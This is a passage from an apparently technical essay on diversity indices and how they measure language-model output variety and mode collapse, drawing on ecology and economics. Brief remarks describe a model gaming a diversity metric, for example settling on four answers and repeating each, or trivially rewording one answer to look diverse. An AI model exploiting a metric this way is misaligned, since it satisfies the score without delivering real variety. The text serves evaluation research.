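| Order | Effective number of groups | Weight of the coded attacks | Average within groups | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 2 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| q = 1 | 1.65 | 20% | 2.64 | 4.35 |
| q = 2 | 1.47 | 6% | 2.09 | 3.08 |

Order 1 is the only order at which each group's weight always equals its share of the outputs. Van Dam cites a proof that it is also the only order that satisfies the usual axioms and splits diversity into independent components within and between groups. This is a good reason to use the order 1 index, the exponential of Shannon entropy, for grouped data. The reason is weaker when groups are the same size, such as 50 answers to each of 100 prompts, because equal groups have equal weights at every order.

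Van Dam uses this split to measure disparity when categories share features. Dividing the diversity of all occupations by the average diversity of occupations within an industry gives an effective number of industries that accounts for overlap. In the earlier example of three industries with identical pairwise similarities, this number is 2.08 when all three share the same occupation and 1.89 when each pair shares a different one. In American census data, the ordinary effective number of industries grew from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960, but the number that accounts for shared occupations fell from about 10 in 1900 to about 4 in recent decades.

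### The economists' axioms for concentration

Economists have a similar list for concentration, which should rise when diversity falls. Hannah and Kay's *Concentration in Modern Industry* (1977) requires an index to rise when a firm takes sales from a smaller one and when two firms merge. The index should fall when a sufficiently small firm enters the market and the existing firms keep their relative sizes. A new firm's effect on the index should approach zero as its market share does.

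The merger condition follows from two of the axioms for shares. A merger moves all of one firm's sales to another, which is the opposite of a Robin Hood transfer, and leaves an empty category that the index ignores. The entry condition applies only to small firms because a very large newcomer would dominate the market. Under the HHI, measured from 0 to 1, a newcomer with share s lowers concentration only if s is below 2 × HHI / (1 + HHI). For the even set, the limit is 18%.

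The condition on very small new categories excludes Pielou evenness, which falls from 1 to 0.63 in the earlier example no matter how small the third category is. Richness also fails, because every new category raises it by one. Hannah and Kay's index is the Hill number in different notation, so economists and ecologists reached the same formula from different requirements.

The table shows how well the main indices satisfy the axioms. For the HHI, a transfer to a rarer category should lower the index. "Weak" means that such a transfer never moves the index in the wrong direction but may leave it unchanged. All the indices are symmetric, and the evenness indices use only categories that occur.

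| Index | Ignores empty categories | Transfer principle | Continuous | Replication | Whole depends only on groups' sizes and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | yes | weak | no | yes | yes |
| Hill numbers, finite q above 0 | yes | strict | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/(largest share) | yes | weak | yes | yes | yes |
| Shannon entropy | yes | strict | yes | no | yes |
| Gini-Simpson, HHI | yes | strict | yes | no | yes |
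| R × (1 - G) | yes | strict | yes | yes | no |
| Pielou evenness | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Gini coefficient | yes | no | no | no | no |

### Axioms for distances

When an evaluator has distances between outputs instead of categories, different axioms are natural. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (Dowden, 2018), a revision of a 2011 paper, is an early attempt to state them. It proposes that adding a new item should raise diversity and adding a duplicate should leave it unchanged. Diversity should also rise when any distance rises and none falls, and it should vary continuously with the distances. Changing the unit of distance shouldn't affect which set ranks higher. Every existing measure Dowden examined seemed to fail one of the first two requirements.

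He then built measures that satisfy all of them. One measure scores a pair of items by the distance between them. For a larger set, it takes the harmonic mean of all the pairwise distances, which is zero if the set contains a duplicate, and adds the highest score of any subset with one item fewer. Computing this directly means going through every subset, which quickly becomes impractical.

Dowden also found that a plausible extra axiom leads to a contradiction. Under this axiom, if the total distance from a new item to the existing items is fixed, diversity is highest when the new item is equally far from all of them. But adding many copies of an existing item changes the total distance without changing the score, and the axioms then rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

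Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, proposed a shorter list for sets of a fixed size:

- **Monotonicity:** if at least one distance increases and none decreases, diversity increases.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with an item that isn't in the set increases diversity.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the distances cause only small changes in diversity.

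Continuity excludes some artificial indices that satisfy monotonicity and uniqueness. For example, an index could count the distinct items and use their mean distance only to break ties. Someone could then get a nearly perfect score by piling the items into a few clusters and moving the items in each cluster very slightly apart.

None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfied all three axioms. Dowden's measures appear to satisfy all three, at least for distances that obey the triangle inequality, but the comparison did not include them. In the table, "fast" means that an index takes about n^2 steps for n outputs, and "NP-hard" means that no known method is fast for every large set.

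| Index | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance (or its multiple, SumAverage) | yes | no | yes | n^2 |
| Largest distance, or the sum of each item's largest | no | no | yes | n^2 |
| Smallest distance, or the sum of each item's smallest | no | no | yes | n^2 |
| Energy (minus the average of 1/distance^γ) | no | no | yes | n^2 |
| Most items that are all more than t apart | no | no | no | NP-hard |
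| Fraction of items that are distinct | no | yes | no | n |
| Length of the shortest round trip through all items | no | no | yes | NP-hard |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes | n^3 |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | no | no | yes | n^3 |
| Rényi kernel entropy | yes | no | yes | n^2 |
| Leinster-Cobbold index | yes | no | yes | n^2 |
| MultiDimVolume | yes | yes | yes | NP-hard |
| IntegralMaxClique | yes | yes | yes | NP-hard |

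Mean pairwise distance can be highest when many of the points are identical. Consider 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. If they form a regular grid, their mean distance is 0.71. If four are placed at each corner, it is 0.91, the highest possible value. A model trained to maximise this index could therefore settle on four very different answers and repeat each of them.

The Vendi Score can fall when an output moves away from all the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three points on a circle and measure the similarity of each pair by the cosine of the angle between them. The first two points are 0.6 radians apart, and the third is 1.4 radians beyond the second. Moving the third point 0.1 radians farther from both lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

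This example depends partly on negative similarities, because the first and third points are more than 90° apart. Replacing a vector with its opposite doesn't change the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, so it doesn't change the Vendi Score. Moving a point towards the opposite side of the circle can therefore lower the score. The move in this example also lowers the Rényi kernel entropy, from 0.636 to 0.612. The table lists that index as monotone, but this holds only when no similarity is negative.

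The Vendi Score can fall as points move apart even when all similarities are positive. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a Gaussian kernel, which is always positive. One point is at distance 1 from each of two others, and as the distance between those two grows from 1.76 to 1.99, the Vendi Score falls from 2.294 to 2.288. A violation of this size, about 0.3%, would hardly affect a comparison between a varied model and a collapsed one. It matters more when the differences being measured are small, or when a training method repeatedly exploits the flaw.

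An index can also be a poor measure but a good training target. Energy falls to minus infinity if a set contains even one exact duplicate, so it gives the same value for one duplicate as for 50. But maximising it pushes the closest items apart, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider it safe to optimise.

MultiDimVolume is one of two measures constructed to show that the axioms are compatible. For each subset size k from 2 to the total number of items, it finds the k items whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up those products. For three items with distances of 2, 2 and 1, the best pair contributes 2 and the full set contributes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, for a total of 6. If the two closest items become duplicates, the full set contributes nothing and the score falls to 2.

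For each distance threshold t, IntegralMaxClique finds the largest group of items that are all at least t apart, breaking ties by the greatest total pairwise distance. It then integrates that total over all t. For the same three items, the total is 5 for thresholds up to 1 and 2 for thresholds from 1 to 2, so the score is 7.

Computing either measure is at least as hard as finding the largest fully connected group in a network, which is NP-hard. Mironov and Prokhorenkova left open whether any measure can satisfy all three axioms and also be fast to compute. They did rule out measures whose score is the sum of a term for one item's distances to the others and a term for the remaining items. Mean pairwise distance has this form for sets of a fixed size, which makes it easy to update when one output changes.

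### Geometric Kernel Diversity

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues solved part of this problem for Euclidean inputs, meaning distances between points in ordinary space of any dimension. Their index gives each output a mound of volume 1 that is highest at the output's position and slopes away in all directions. The diversity of the set is the volume that the mounds cover together, with overlaps counted once:

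GKD = integral of φ(distance from z to the nearest output) over all positions z

Here φ is the height of a mound at a given distance from its centre. If the outputs are identical, the mounds coincide and the score is 1. If m distinct outputs are very far apart, the score approaches m, so it is another effective number.

With their preferred φ, two outputs at distance r have a score of

1 + r / sqrt(r^2 + 4σ^2)

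where σ sets the width of the mounds. When σ is 1, the score is 1 for identical outputs, 1.45 at distance 1 and 1.98 at distance 10.

One of their tests shows how Geometric Kernel Diversity differs from mean pairwise distance. Four points lie on a line, two at 0 and two at 0.5. Moving one point from 0.5 to 0.25 gives the set three distinct points instead of two, so the uniqueness axiom requires a higher score. Geometric Kernel Diversity rises from 1.243 to 1.248, but mean pairwise distance falls from 0.333 to 0.292.

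The index satisfies all three axioms on Euclidean inputs. Monotonicity was the hardest to prove, because moving gradually from one arrangement to a more spread-out one may require some distances to shrink along the way. Ban and colleagues therefore represent φ as a mixture of Gaussian curves, apply a known comparison theorem to each curve, and combine the results.

For n outputs, the exact calculation takes about n log n steps in one or two dimensions and n^2 in three. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so an evaluator would need the randomised approximation. This method picks a random point inside a random output's mound, then keeps picking outputs at random until it finds one whose mound contains that point. The expected number of picks equals the diversity score. For 100 outputs, about 1.2 million picks are enough to come within 5% of the true score with 95% probability,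 and a computer can do this quickly. The axioms apply to the exact score, but the estimate can vary slightly from run to run.

This is progress, because the two measures from 2025 remain NP-hard to compute even on Euclidean inputs. But the general problem is still open for distances that don't come from points in space, such as a person's or a language model's ratings of how different two stories are. Nobody has found a fast exact method for four or more dimensions either.

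The axioms also leave the choice of σ to the evaluator. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a Euclidean distance of 0.63. Their score is 1.30 if σ is 1 and 1.95 if σ is 0.1, so the same pair can count as little more than one output or as almost two. The Vendi Score with a Gaussian kernel has the same weakness.

### The conflict over duplicates

Mironov and Prokhorenkova also prove that an index with uniqueness and continuity can't depend on which items are duplicated. If two sets have the same size and contain the same distinct items, they must have the same score.

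To see why, suppose that adding a second copy of "time is a river" to a set gave a higher score than adding a second copy of "time is a thief". Now change the second "time is a thief" slightly, so that it is no longer an exact copy. Continuity implies that if the change is small enough, this set still scores lower than the set with two copies of "time is a river". But uniqueness requires it to score higher, because it has a new item where the other set has a duplicate. Both can't be true, so the original scores must have been equal.

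Uniqueness and continuity together conflict with the strict transfer principle. Suppose an even set contains ten exact copies of each of ten outputs, and a collapsed set contains 91 copies of one of those outputs and one copy of each of the other nine. Both sets have 100 items and the same ten distinct outputs, so any index with uniqueness and continuity gives them the same score. The strict transfer principle requires the even set to score higher, so no index can satisfy all three requirements. None of these papers states this conflict; it is an inference from comparing their axioms.

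If the ten outputs are very far apart, Geometric Kernel Diversity is close to 10 for both sets, while the Hill number of order 1 is 10 for one set and 1.65 for the other. Mean pairwise distance also separates the sets, at 0.91 and 0.17 respectively, if every two different outputs are at distance 1.

The conflict remains when a model rewords its favourite answer instead of copying it. By continuity, 91 sufficiently similar rewordings must score almost the same as 91 copies. How similar they must be depends on the index and on settings such as σ, but a model that makes only trivial changes to one answer could still look nearly as diverse as one that uses all ten answers equally.

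*Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani et al., 2026) directly requires that adding an exact duplicate leave diversity unchanged. Its index, PLDiv, connects points at increasing distances, records the distance at which each pair of clusters joins, and takes a quarter of the sum of the squared distances. Copies join at distance zero and add nothing, so the even and collapsed sets score the same here too. But the index doesn't satisfy uniqueness. Points at 0, 0 and 1 score 0.25, and moving one of the duplicates to 0.5 halves the score.

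Ba and colleagues trace this requirement to Leinster and Cobbold, but the Leinster-Cobbold index treats duplicates differently. Merging two identical categories and adding their shares leaves the index unchanged. The copies still count towards the merged category's share, so the index can show that one answer dominates.

Which axioms are appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The axioms for distances fit well if the evaluator wants to measure coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible outputs a set reaches. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably. An exact copy of any attack already in a red-team set tests nothing new. A different attack of the same kind may still be useful, and an index that satisfies uniqueness gives credit for it.

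Mode collapse changes how often each kind of output appears, so evaluators need an index that satisfies the strict transfer principle. Such an index can't satisfy both uniqueness and continuity. The Leinster-Cobbold index and mean pairwise distance violate uniqueness, which is acceptable in a measurement but risky in a training target, as the example of points in the corners of the square shows. Because frequency matters, evaluators checking for collapse also shouldn't remove exact duplicates first. Doing so would reduce the even set and the collapsed set to the same ten outputs, and any index would then give them the same score.

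## How much should rare categories count?

The axioms do not fix the order q, which sets how much weight an index gives to rare categories. The choice of q matters little when the shares are nearly equal, but it can decide the result when they are skewed. The comparisons below treat every share as known exactly, although a real sample would miss some rare categories. The sets are hypothetical and the calculations are illustrative, except where a source is named.

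### Two sets that change places

Set U has half its outputs in one category and 1% in each of fifty others. Set V has its outputs split equally among five categories. If each set held 100 answers about time, U might have 50 that compare time to a river and one for each of fifty other metaphors, while V might have 20 for each of five metaphors.

| Index | U | V | Higher diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
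| Richness (q = 0) | 51 | 5 | U |
| Shannon entropy | 2.65 | 1.61 | U |
| exp(H) (q = 1) | 14.1 | 5 | U |
| Gini-Simpson | 0.745 | 0.80 | V |
| 1/(sum of p_i squared) (q = 2) | 3.9 | 5 | V |
| 1/(largest share) (q to infinity) | 2 | 5 | V |

Entropy and Simpson concentration are both standard measures of diversity, but they rank the sets differently. Converting both to effective numbers puts them in the same unit without changing the rankings.

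This happens because q changes how much each category contributes to the sum of p_i^q. At order 0 every category adds 1, so U's large category makes up only 1/51 of the sum, or 2%. At order 1 it makes up 50%. At order 2 it makes up 0.25 out of 0.255, or 98%, which leaves 2% for the fifty rare categories combined.

A diversity profile is the curve of Hill numbers plotted against q. The profile of V is a flat line at 5, and the profile of U falls from 51 towards 2, crossing that line at a q of about 1.68. U therefore ranks higher below that value of q, and V ranks higher above it. A steep profile also indicates that a few categories dominate a long tail.

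France and Albinsson found a similar reversal when they compared the words that language models used about American cities. Relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 had a smaller proportion of words that occurred only once, which suggests less variety, but higher entropy and lower Simpson concentration, which suggest more. This reversal is less clear-cut than the one between U and V because ChatGPT and Mistral wrote much longer answers, and the proportion of one-off words tends to fall as a text gets longer. They also used more distinct words in total.

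The students' answers also ranked differently on different indices. Compared with selected model settings, their normalised entropy (Pielou evenness applied to words) was the highest in both sentence-completion tasks and second highest in word association, but their Simpson concentration was average. France and Albinsson suggest that the students used a broad vocabulary fairly evenly overall but shared a few obvious associations with each city. Simpson concentration depends mostly on those shared associations.

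### Saturation

Suppose a model spreads its outputs evenly over 100 categories, and training cuts these to 50, still evenly used. The effective number of categories halves at every order. Shannon entropy falls by 15%, from 4.61 to 3.91, and the Gini-Simpson index falls by only 1%, from 0.99 to 0.98. A developer who plotted the Gini-Simpson index during training might not notice the loss.

The ecologist Hurlbert defended this behaviour in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971). He interpreted the index as the chance that two individuals that meet belong to different species, and pointed out that 2, 10 and 100 equally common species give 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. He thought that once a community has a moderate number of species, extra ones may add little complexity for an animal living in it. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks for two metaphors will probably get two different ones whether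 the model has 50 metaphors or 100.

The defence works for that user, but the same change doubles the chance that the second metaphor repeats the first, from 1% to 2%. Hurlbert himself suggested using the reciprocal, 1/(sum of p_i squared), for collections whose scores cluster near the top of the scale.

Taking the reciprocal corrects the scale, but it helps less when the shares are skewed, because squaring has already removed nearly all the information about rare categories. If each of U's fifty rare categories splits into two equal ones of 0.5%, richness rises from 51 to 101 and the effective number at order 1 rises from 14.1 to 20. At order 2 it rises only from 3.92 to 3.96. It would stay below 4 however many rare categories there were, because the large category alone adds 0.25 to the sum of squares.

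### Evenness and its divisor

Evenness indices can fall when a model gains a new kind of output. If a model splits its outputs equally between two categories and then starts to put 1% in a third, each of the original two holds 49.5%. Entropy rises from 0.693 to 0.742, but Pielou evenness falls from 1 to 0.742/1.099 = 0.68, because its divisor, the log of the number of categories, rises from ln 2 to ln 3.

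Some ecologists consider this behaviour correct, although it looks like a defect. *The Usefulness of Evenness* (Chisholm, 2026) shows that the axioms economists use for inequality imply that evenness falls when a very rare species arrives. A community with abundances of 1, 1 and 1,000 does seem less even than one with 1 and 1,000. The two indices that Chisholm recommends also fall in the earlier example. Hill evenness, which is the effective number divided by the richness, drops from 1 to 0.70 at order 1, and one minus the Gini coefficient drops from 1 to 0.68. A fall in any of these indices does not mean that diversity has fallen.

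Chisholm has a different objection to Pielou evenness, which is that combining many equally large communities with the same shares but no species in common moves the index toward 1, however uneven each community is. Pooling outputs across prompts could easily have the same effect. If a model's outputs on each of 100 prompts are as concentrated as the collapsed set, and no two prompts share an answer, Pielou evenness is 0.217 for each prompt but 0.74 for the pooled outputs. Hill evenness is 0.165 in both cases.

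The purpose of the divisor is to make sets with different numbers of categories comparable. *Evenness indices once again* (2015) argues that without such an adjustment, nobody could tell whether two scores differed because of the number of species or because of the shape of the distribution. Hurlbert wanted to adjust for the lowest possible score as well as the highest. His preferred version is

adjusted evenness = (observed value - minimum) / (maximum - minimum)

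where both limits assume the observed number of categories and outputs. The minimum occurs when every category but one has a single output. The collapsed set has exactly this form, so it scores 0.

An evaluator can instead divide by the logarithm of the number of valid categories on a fixed list, including those the model never used. With a list of ten, the score of the model that gained a third category now rises from 0.693/2.303 = 0.30 to 0.742/2.303 = 0.32, because dividing every set's entropy by the same constant doesn't change the ranking.

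The fixed divisor also makes the index measure variety as well as balance. Two equal categories scored 1 before and now score 0.30, because the model has left eight of the ten unused. This can reverse a comparison. When the divisor depends on the categories observed, V scores 1 and U scores 0.67. When the divisor for both sets is based on U's list of 51 categories, V falls to 0.41 and U stays at 0.67.

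The score also depends on the length of the list. With 100 categories on the list, an even split between two of them would score 0.15. Scores can therefore be compared only if they use the same list, and an evaluator who adds far-fetched categories will make every model look worse.

### The case for the tail

Leinster describes two viewpoints with a pair of bird communities. The first has four species, but most of its birds belong to one of them. The second has only three of those species, in equal numbers. Someone who thinks every species is precious will prefer the first, while someone who cares about the balance of the community, because common species have the most influence, will prefer the second. Leinster regards these viewpoints as the ends of a continuum and doesn't think either is wrong.

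Evaluators have good reasons to care about rare outputs, since one may expose a security flaw or be the only original idea among a hundred stock answers. High orders can also miss a large loss of variety. Suppose training removes half of U's rare categories and the other twenty-five grow to 2% each. Richness falls from 51 to 26, and the effective number at order 1 falls from 14.1 to 10. At order 2 it falls only from 3.92 to 3.85, so a developer who tracked only the Simpson concentration would see almost no change.

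Alroy (2025), in *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, argues that ecologists should estimate richness and give up evenness indices and the higher Hill numbers, mainly because a single dominant species controls them. He removed the most common species from each of 2,580 inventories of trees and animals and compared the scores before and after. The inventories' rankings barely changed under two estimates of richness, with rank correlations of about 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 for the exponential of entropy, 0.87 for the effective number at order 2 and 0.76 for Pielou evenness.

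Alroy also paired inventories that had similar numbers of rare species. The correlation between paired inventories was 0.84 for the richness estimates, 0.63 and 0.50 for the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2, and only 0.09 for Pielou evenness. However, the test's design favours richness, because he matched the inventories on their rare species and largely ignored the common ones. There was therefore little reason to expect an index that depends on common species to agree within a pair.

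A test for mode collapse needs the sensitivity that Alroy criticises. Removing the dominant category from the collapsed set leaves nine equal categories, so richness falls from 10 to 9 while the effective number at order 1 rises from 1.65 to 9. An index that hardly changed after this removal could not have detected the collapse. Chisholm similarly argues that a useful evenness index should respond to the addition or removal of one very abundant species.

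Rarity is also a poor stand-in for importance. Hurlbert cites the fungus that causes chestnut blight, which had very low productivity in the forests of the eastern United States but greatly changed them. He still rejected the complaint that diversity indices undervalue such species, comparing it to the complaint that a tree's weight is insensitive to its leaves, which the tree needs. If a few rare outputs matter because they are dangerous, an evaluator can record how dangerous they are. Choosing a low order would give harmless rare outputs the same extra weight.

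### The case for the head

People who use a model mostly see its common outputs. Someone who asks U for a metaphor will get the dominant metaphor half the time, even though U also produces fifty others. With V, no metaphor appears more than a fifth of the time. If the complaint is that a model repeats itself, a high-order index measures the problem more directly.

Errors also collect in the tail. At temperatures of about 1.6 and above, France and Albinsson found that some answers began normally and then drifted into odd symbols or fragments of several languages. They requested replacements for the clearly broken ones. An automatic pipeline might keep them and count each as its own category. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs from V are garbled in different ways and the other 95 stay evenly divided among the original 5 categories. Richness doubles from 5 to 10, but the effective number rises only to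 6.1 at order 1 and 5.5 at order 2, so the errors inflate measured diversity much less at higher orders.

Even a rare output that makes sense may add little, yet a count of distinct words counts an unusual compound the same as a new idea. Gemini's high-temperature answers came closest to the students' on diversity indices, but much of their variety came from compounds such as "walletemptying" and "bachelorettepacked". France and Albinsson concluded that these reflected unusual wording more than a wider range of topics.

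These are partly arguments for better categories and quality filters, which would make low orders safer to use. But no filter is perfect, and an evaluator who can't inspect the rare outputs has reason to give them less weight.

### The case for q = 1

Jost argues that order 1 is special because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency. Orders below 1 give disproportionate weight to rare species, and orders above 1 to common ones. He thinks this proportional weighting explains why Shannon entropy is central to several sciences, and that biologists would have arrived at its exponential even if information theory did not exist.

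Order 1 weights each category by its share of the outputs. For example, U's large category has half the outputs, and it supplies half the sum of p_i^q only when q = 1. Order 1 also weights groups of outputs by their sizes.

Weighting by frequency can still give the tail more influence than the head. In U, the fifty rare categories hold half the outputs but contribute 2.30 of the total entropy of 2.65, or 87%, because each of their outputs is much more surprising. The large category contributes the other 0.35. Order 1 is therefore neutral in one specific mathematical sense, and someone who mainly cares about repetition can reasonably find that it gives the tail too much influence.

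The security example shows that the question being studied can call for an order other than 1. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman followed Jost in using the exponential of entropy, which is the effective number of order 1, and got 1.39 for the three families of desktop operating systems. They were concerned that one flaw could compromise a huge number of machines. If an attacker targets the most common system, the fraction of machines at risk is the largest share, 91.5%, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.09 (order infinity). If the attacker instead picks a machine at random and attacks every machine with the same system, the expected fraction at risk is the Simpson concentration, about 84%, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.19 (order 2).

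Jost's argument is most persuasive when an evaluator has no particular use in mind or has to combine groups of different sizes. It makes order 1 a good default, but an evaluator with a specific question about users or attackers may need a different order.

### Hurlbert's objection to a single scale

Hurlbert called species diversity a "nonconcept" and doubted that these indices measured anything. He wrote that communities have no intrinsic order on a scale of diversity. An index has to weigh the number of species against their evenness, and he saw no objective way to set the weights because "diversity" had no single definition. As a result, ecologists had many indices, "each supported by at least one person's intuition".

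He proposed asking narrower questions whose answers have a plain meaning. One was the chance that two individuals belong to different species. Another was the number of species that someone would expect to meet in n encounters. When the shares are known and repeat encounters are possible, that number is

E(S_n) = sum of (1 - (1 - p_i)^n)

Each term is the chance that category i appears at least once in n outputs. For U and V this gives:

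| Outputs seen | Expected categories in U | Expected categories in V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 5.78 | 4.46 |
| 50 | 20.7 | 5.00 |

A user can expect slightly more variety from V when asking for two to four outputs, and more from U when asking for five or more. Hurlbert noticed that such curves sometimes cross, and suggested that one community could be richer for an animal that moves little and another for an animal that roams widely. He quoted a similar warning from Yule's work on literary vocabulary, that if one author uses twice as many different words as another in a sample of a given size, it can be a mistake to conclude that the author's whole vocabulary is twice as large.

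Hurlbert didn't want people to adopt his own measures as new general indices either. He saw no value in calculating the probability of an encounter between species unless someone specifically wanted to know that probability. He added that a correlation between an index and another property of a community doesn't show that the index is appropriate.

Jost replied that diversity is meaningful and that ecologists had confused it with the indices used to measure it. His conversion to effective numbers removes many apparent conflicts, such as the one between an entropy of 3.91 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.98 for the same 50 equal categories. It doesn't remove the conflict between U and V, whose scores in the comparison are already effective numbers, so Hurlbert's objection still applies there.

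### Ranking only the clear cases

One response is to rank two sets only when every reasonable index gives the same ranking. A ranking holds at every order only if the sets' diversity profiles don't cross. The profiles of the even set and the collapsed set meet at order 0, where both are 10, and the even set's is higher at every order above 0. An evaluator can therefore call the collapsed set less diverse without defending a particular q, as long as q is above 0. The profiles of U and V cross, so an evaluator who calls one of them more diverse has to specify the order.

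Majorization, which compares the running totals of the shares from largest to smallest, is stricter still. U's totals begin 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and V's begin 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. U's total is higher after one and two categories but lower after three, so neither set majorizes the other. If one did, the majorized set would score at least as high on every index that respects the transfer principle, including the Hill numbers of every order from 0 up.

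Profiles can keep their order even when majorization gives no ranking. Chisholm asks whether a community with abundances of 1, 1 and 10 is more or less even than one with 1, 10 and 10. The running totals are 0.83, 0.92 and 1 for the first and 0.48, 0.95 and 1 for the second, so they cross. Yet the second community has the higher Hill number at every order above 0, for example 2.34 against 1.76 at order 1. The first is ahead only in the share of its rarest species, which is 8% compared with 5%. Since both have three species, an evenness index that gave enough weight to the rarest species could still rank the first one higher.

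An incomplete ranking can still help with a decision. Echenique and colleagues designed a school admissions rule that uses majorization to exclude any class that is clearly less diverse than another feasible one. Majorization doesn't rank the remaining classes against each other, so the school can choose among them by its usual priorities, such as test scores or distance from home. A developer could do the same with several versions of a model, first discarding any version that is less diverse than another at every order and then choosing among the rest by quality.

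### Why decisions still need one number

An incomplete ranking may leave most of the hard cases undecided. A developer who has to release one of two models must still choose when their diversity profiles cross, and a training method needs a single reward to maximise. A company that wants an alert when diversity falls has to choose a measure to track. Quality can break some ties, but not when two models are equally good and differ only in how their outputs are distributed.

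Chisholm defends single-number summaries on practical grounds. If one type of distribution fitted every community, ecologists could report its parameters, which is roughly what Alroy wants them to do. No known model fits every community, so ecologists still need summaries that work for any distribution. Chisholm accepts that some pairs of communities can't be clearly ranked by diversity, but notes that biologists manage with other concepts that have unclear cases, including the concept of a species.

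He also gives an example of an informative summary. In 100 simulations of four species competing for four resources, Hill evenness at order 1 explained 68% of the variation in total biomass, while the abundance of the most common species explained only 10%. This is one simplified model with settings that let each species specialise on its own resource, so the figures are weak evidence about other systems. But they show that a single number can be useful for a particular purpose, and that the wrong one can miss most of the relationship.

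This reply is compatible with much of what Hurlbert wanted. Reporting a single number is defensible when the evaluator states a question and chooses an index that fits it. An evaluator worried about repeated answers can use the Simpson concentration or the diversity of order 2. If users typically request ten outputs, the evaluator can use the expected number of categories in ten. Richness is suitable for measuring how many kinds of output a model ever produces, if the sample is large enough.

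The evaluator should choose the order before seeing the results. When profiles cross, as those of U and V do, someone who chooses afterwards can make either model the winner. Publishing the whole profile alongside the chosen order guards against this, because readers can check whether a different order would reverse the ranking and how different it would have to be.

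## Can the index be estimated from a limited sample?

The shares in U and V were exact, but an evaluator never sees a model's full distribution. A typical test might collect 50 or 100 outputs per prompt, and a set of successful attacks may be smaller still. If a category has share p, the chance that it is missing from n independent outputs is

(1 - p)^n

A category with a 1% share is therefore missing from 90% of samples of 10 outputs and 37% of samples of 100. This matters most for skewed distributions, which have many such categories. U has fifty, so a sample of 100 contains on average only 33 of its 51 categories. A sample of 100 from V almost certainly contains all five of its categories.

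### How the bias depends on the order

The bias of an estimate is the average gap between it and the true value. For U, samples of different sizes give these effective numbers:

| Outputs sampled | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 32.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| True value | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 |

The figures for orders 1 and 2 were calculated by averaging the entropy and the Simpson concentration over all possible samples, then converting the averages to effective numbers. With 100 outputs, richness is 36% too low, and the effective number is 25% too low at order 1 but only 3% too low at order 2. Small samples can also hide differences. With ten outputs, V scores 4.0 at order 1 and U scores 4.2, although the true values are 5 and 14.1.

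Entropy comes out too low even when a sample contains every category, because chance makes the shares in a sample look less even than they really are. A classical approximation, which *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* uses as its starting point, puts the average shortfall at about

(S - 1) / (2n)

where S is the true number of categories and n is the number of outputs. For U and 100 outputs this is 50/200 = 0.25. The exact figure is 0.29, because the approximation works best when n is much larger than S. Adding the shortfall back would require knowing S, which is the hardest quantity to estimate.

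In *Entropic Representation and Estimation of Diversity Indices*, Zhang and Grabchak (2014) give an estimator that doesn't need S. They write entropy as an infinite sum whose v-th term depends on the chance that an output's category is absent from v other outputs. A sample of n outputs gives unbiased estimates of the terms up to v = n - 1, so the estimator omits only the later terms. For U and 100 outputs, it cuts the average shortfall from 0.29 to 0.11. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, but the rate depends on the probability p of the rarest category, so this guarantee is of little use until n is several times 1/p.

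At order 2 the bias has a simple cause. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, show that the average Simpson concentration of a sample is

1/n + ((n - 1)/n) × (true concentration)

The 1/n comes from pairing each output with itself. Simpson's formula for samples leaves out these self-pairs, so it is unbiased at any sample size above one. Mean pairwise distance is unbiased for the same reason. An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If ten outputs all fall into different categories, Simpson's formula gives a concentration of 0 and an infinite effective number.

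*Diversity in Biology* (2019), a review, also reports that corrected estimates at order 2 and above hardly depend on sample size. An evaluator with few outputs might choose order 2 for this reason alone, but that choice can conflict with their judgement about how much rare categories should count. Choosing a lower order would give rare outputs more weight, but it wouldn't make a small sample informative about them.

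### Comparing samples of equal size or equal coverage

When two samples differ in size, the traditional remedy is rarefaction, which cuts the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. Nobody has to draw the subsamples, because a formula gives their average richness. If m outputs remain out of n, the average is

sum over i of (1 - C(n - n_i, m) / C(n, m))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that category i survives. If someone rarefies the collapsed set from 100 outputs to 50, the large category is certain to survive and each of the nine single outputs has an even chance, so the average richness is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues extend this to other orders by computing how many categories would occur once, twice and so on in the smaller sample, then putting those counts into the Hill formula.

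Using samples of equal size removes one source of unfairness, but the samples can still differ in completeness. A hundred outputs can include everything a repetitive model produces and only a fraction of what a varied model produces, so the comparison understates the difference between them. In *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, Chao and Jost (2012) propose comparing samples that are equally complete. They measure completeness by coverage, which here is the share of all the outputs a model would produce that belong to categories already in the sample. One minus the coverage is the chance that the next output will belong to a new category.

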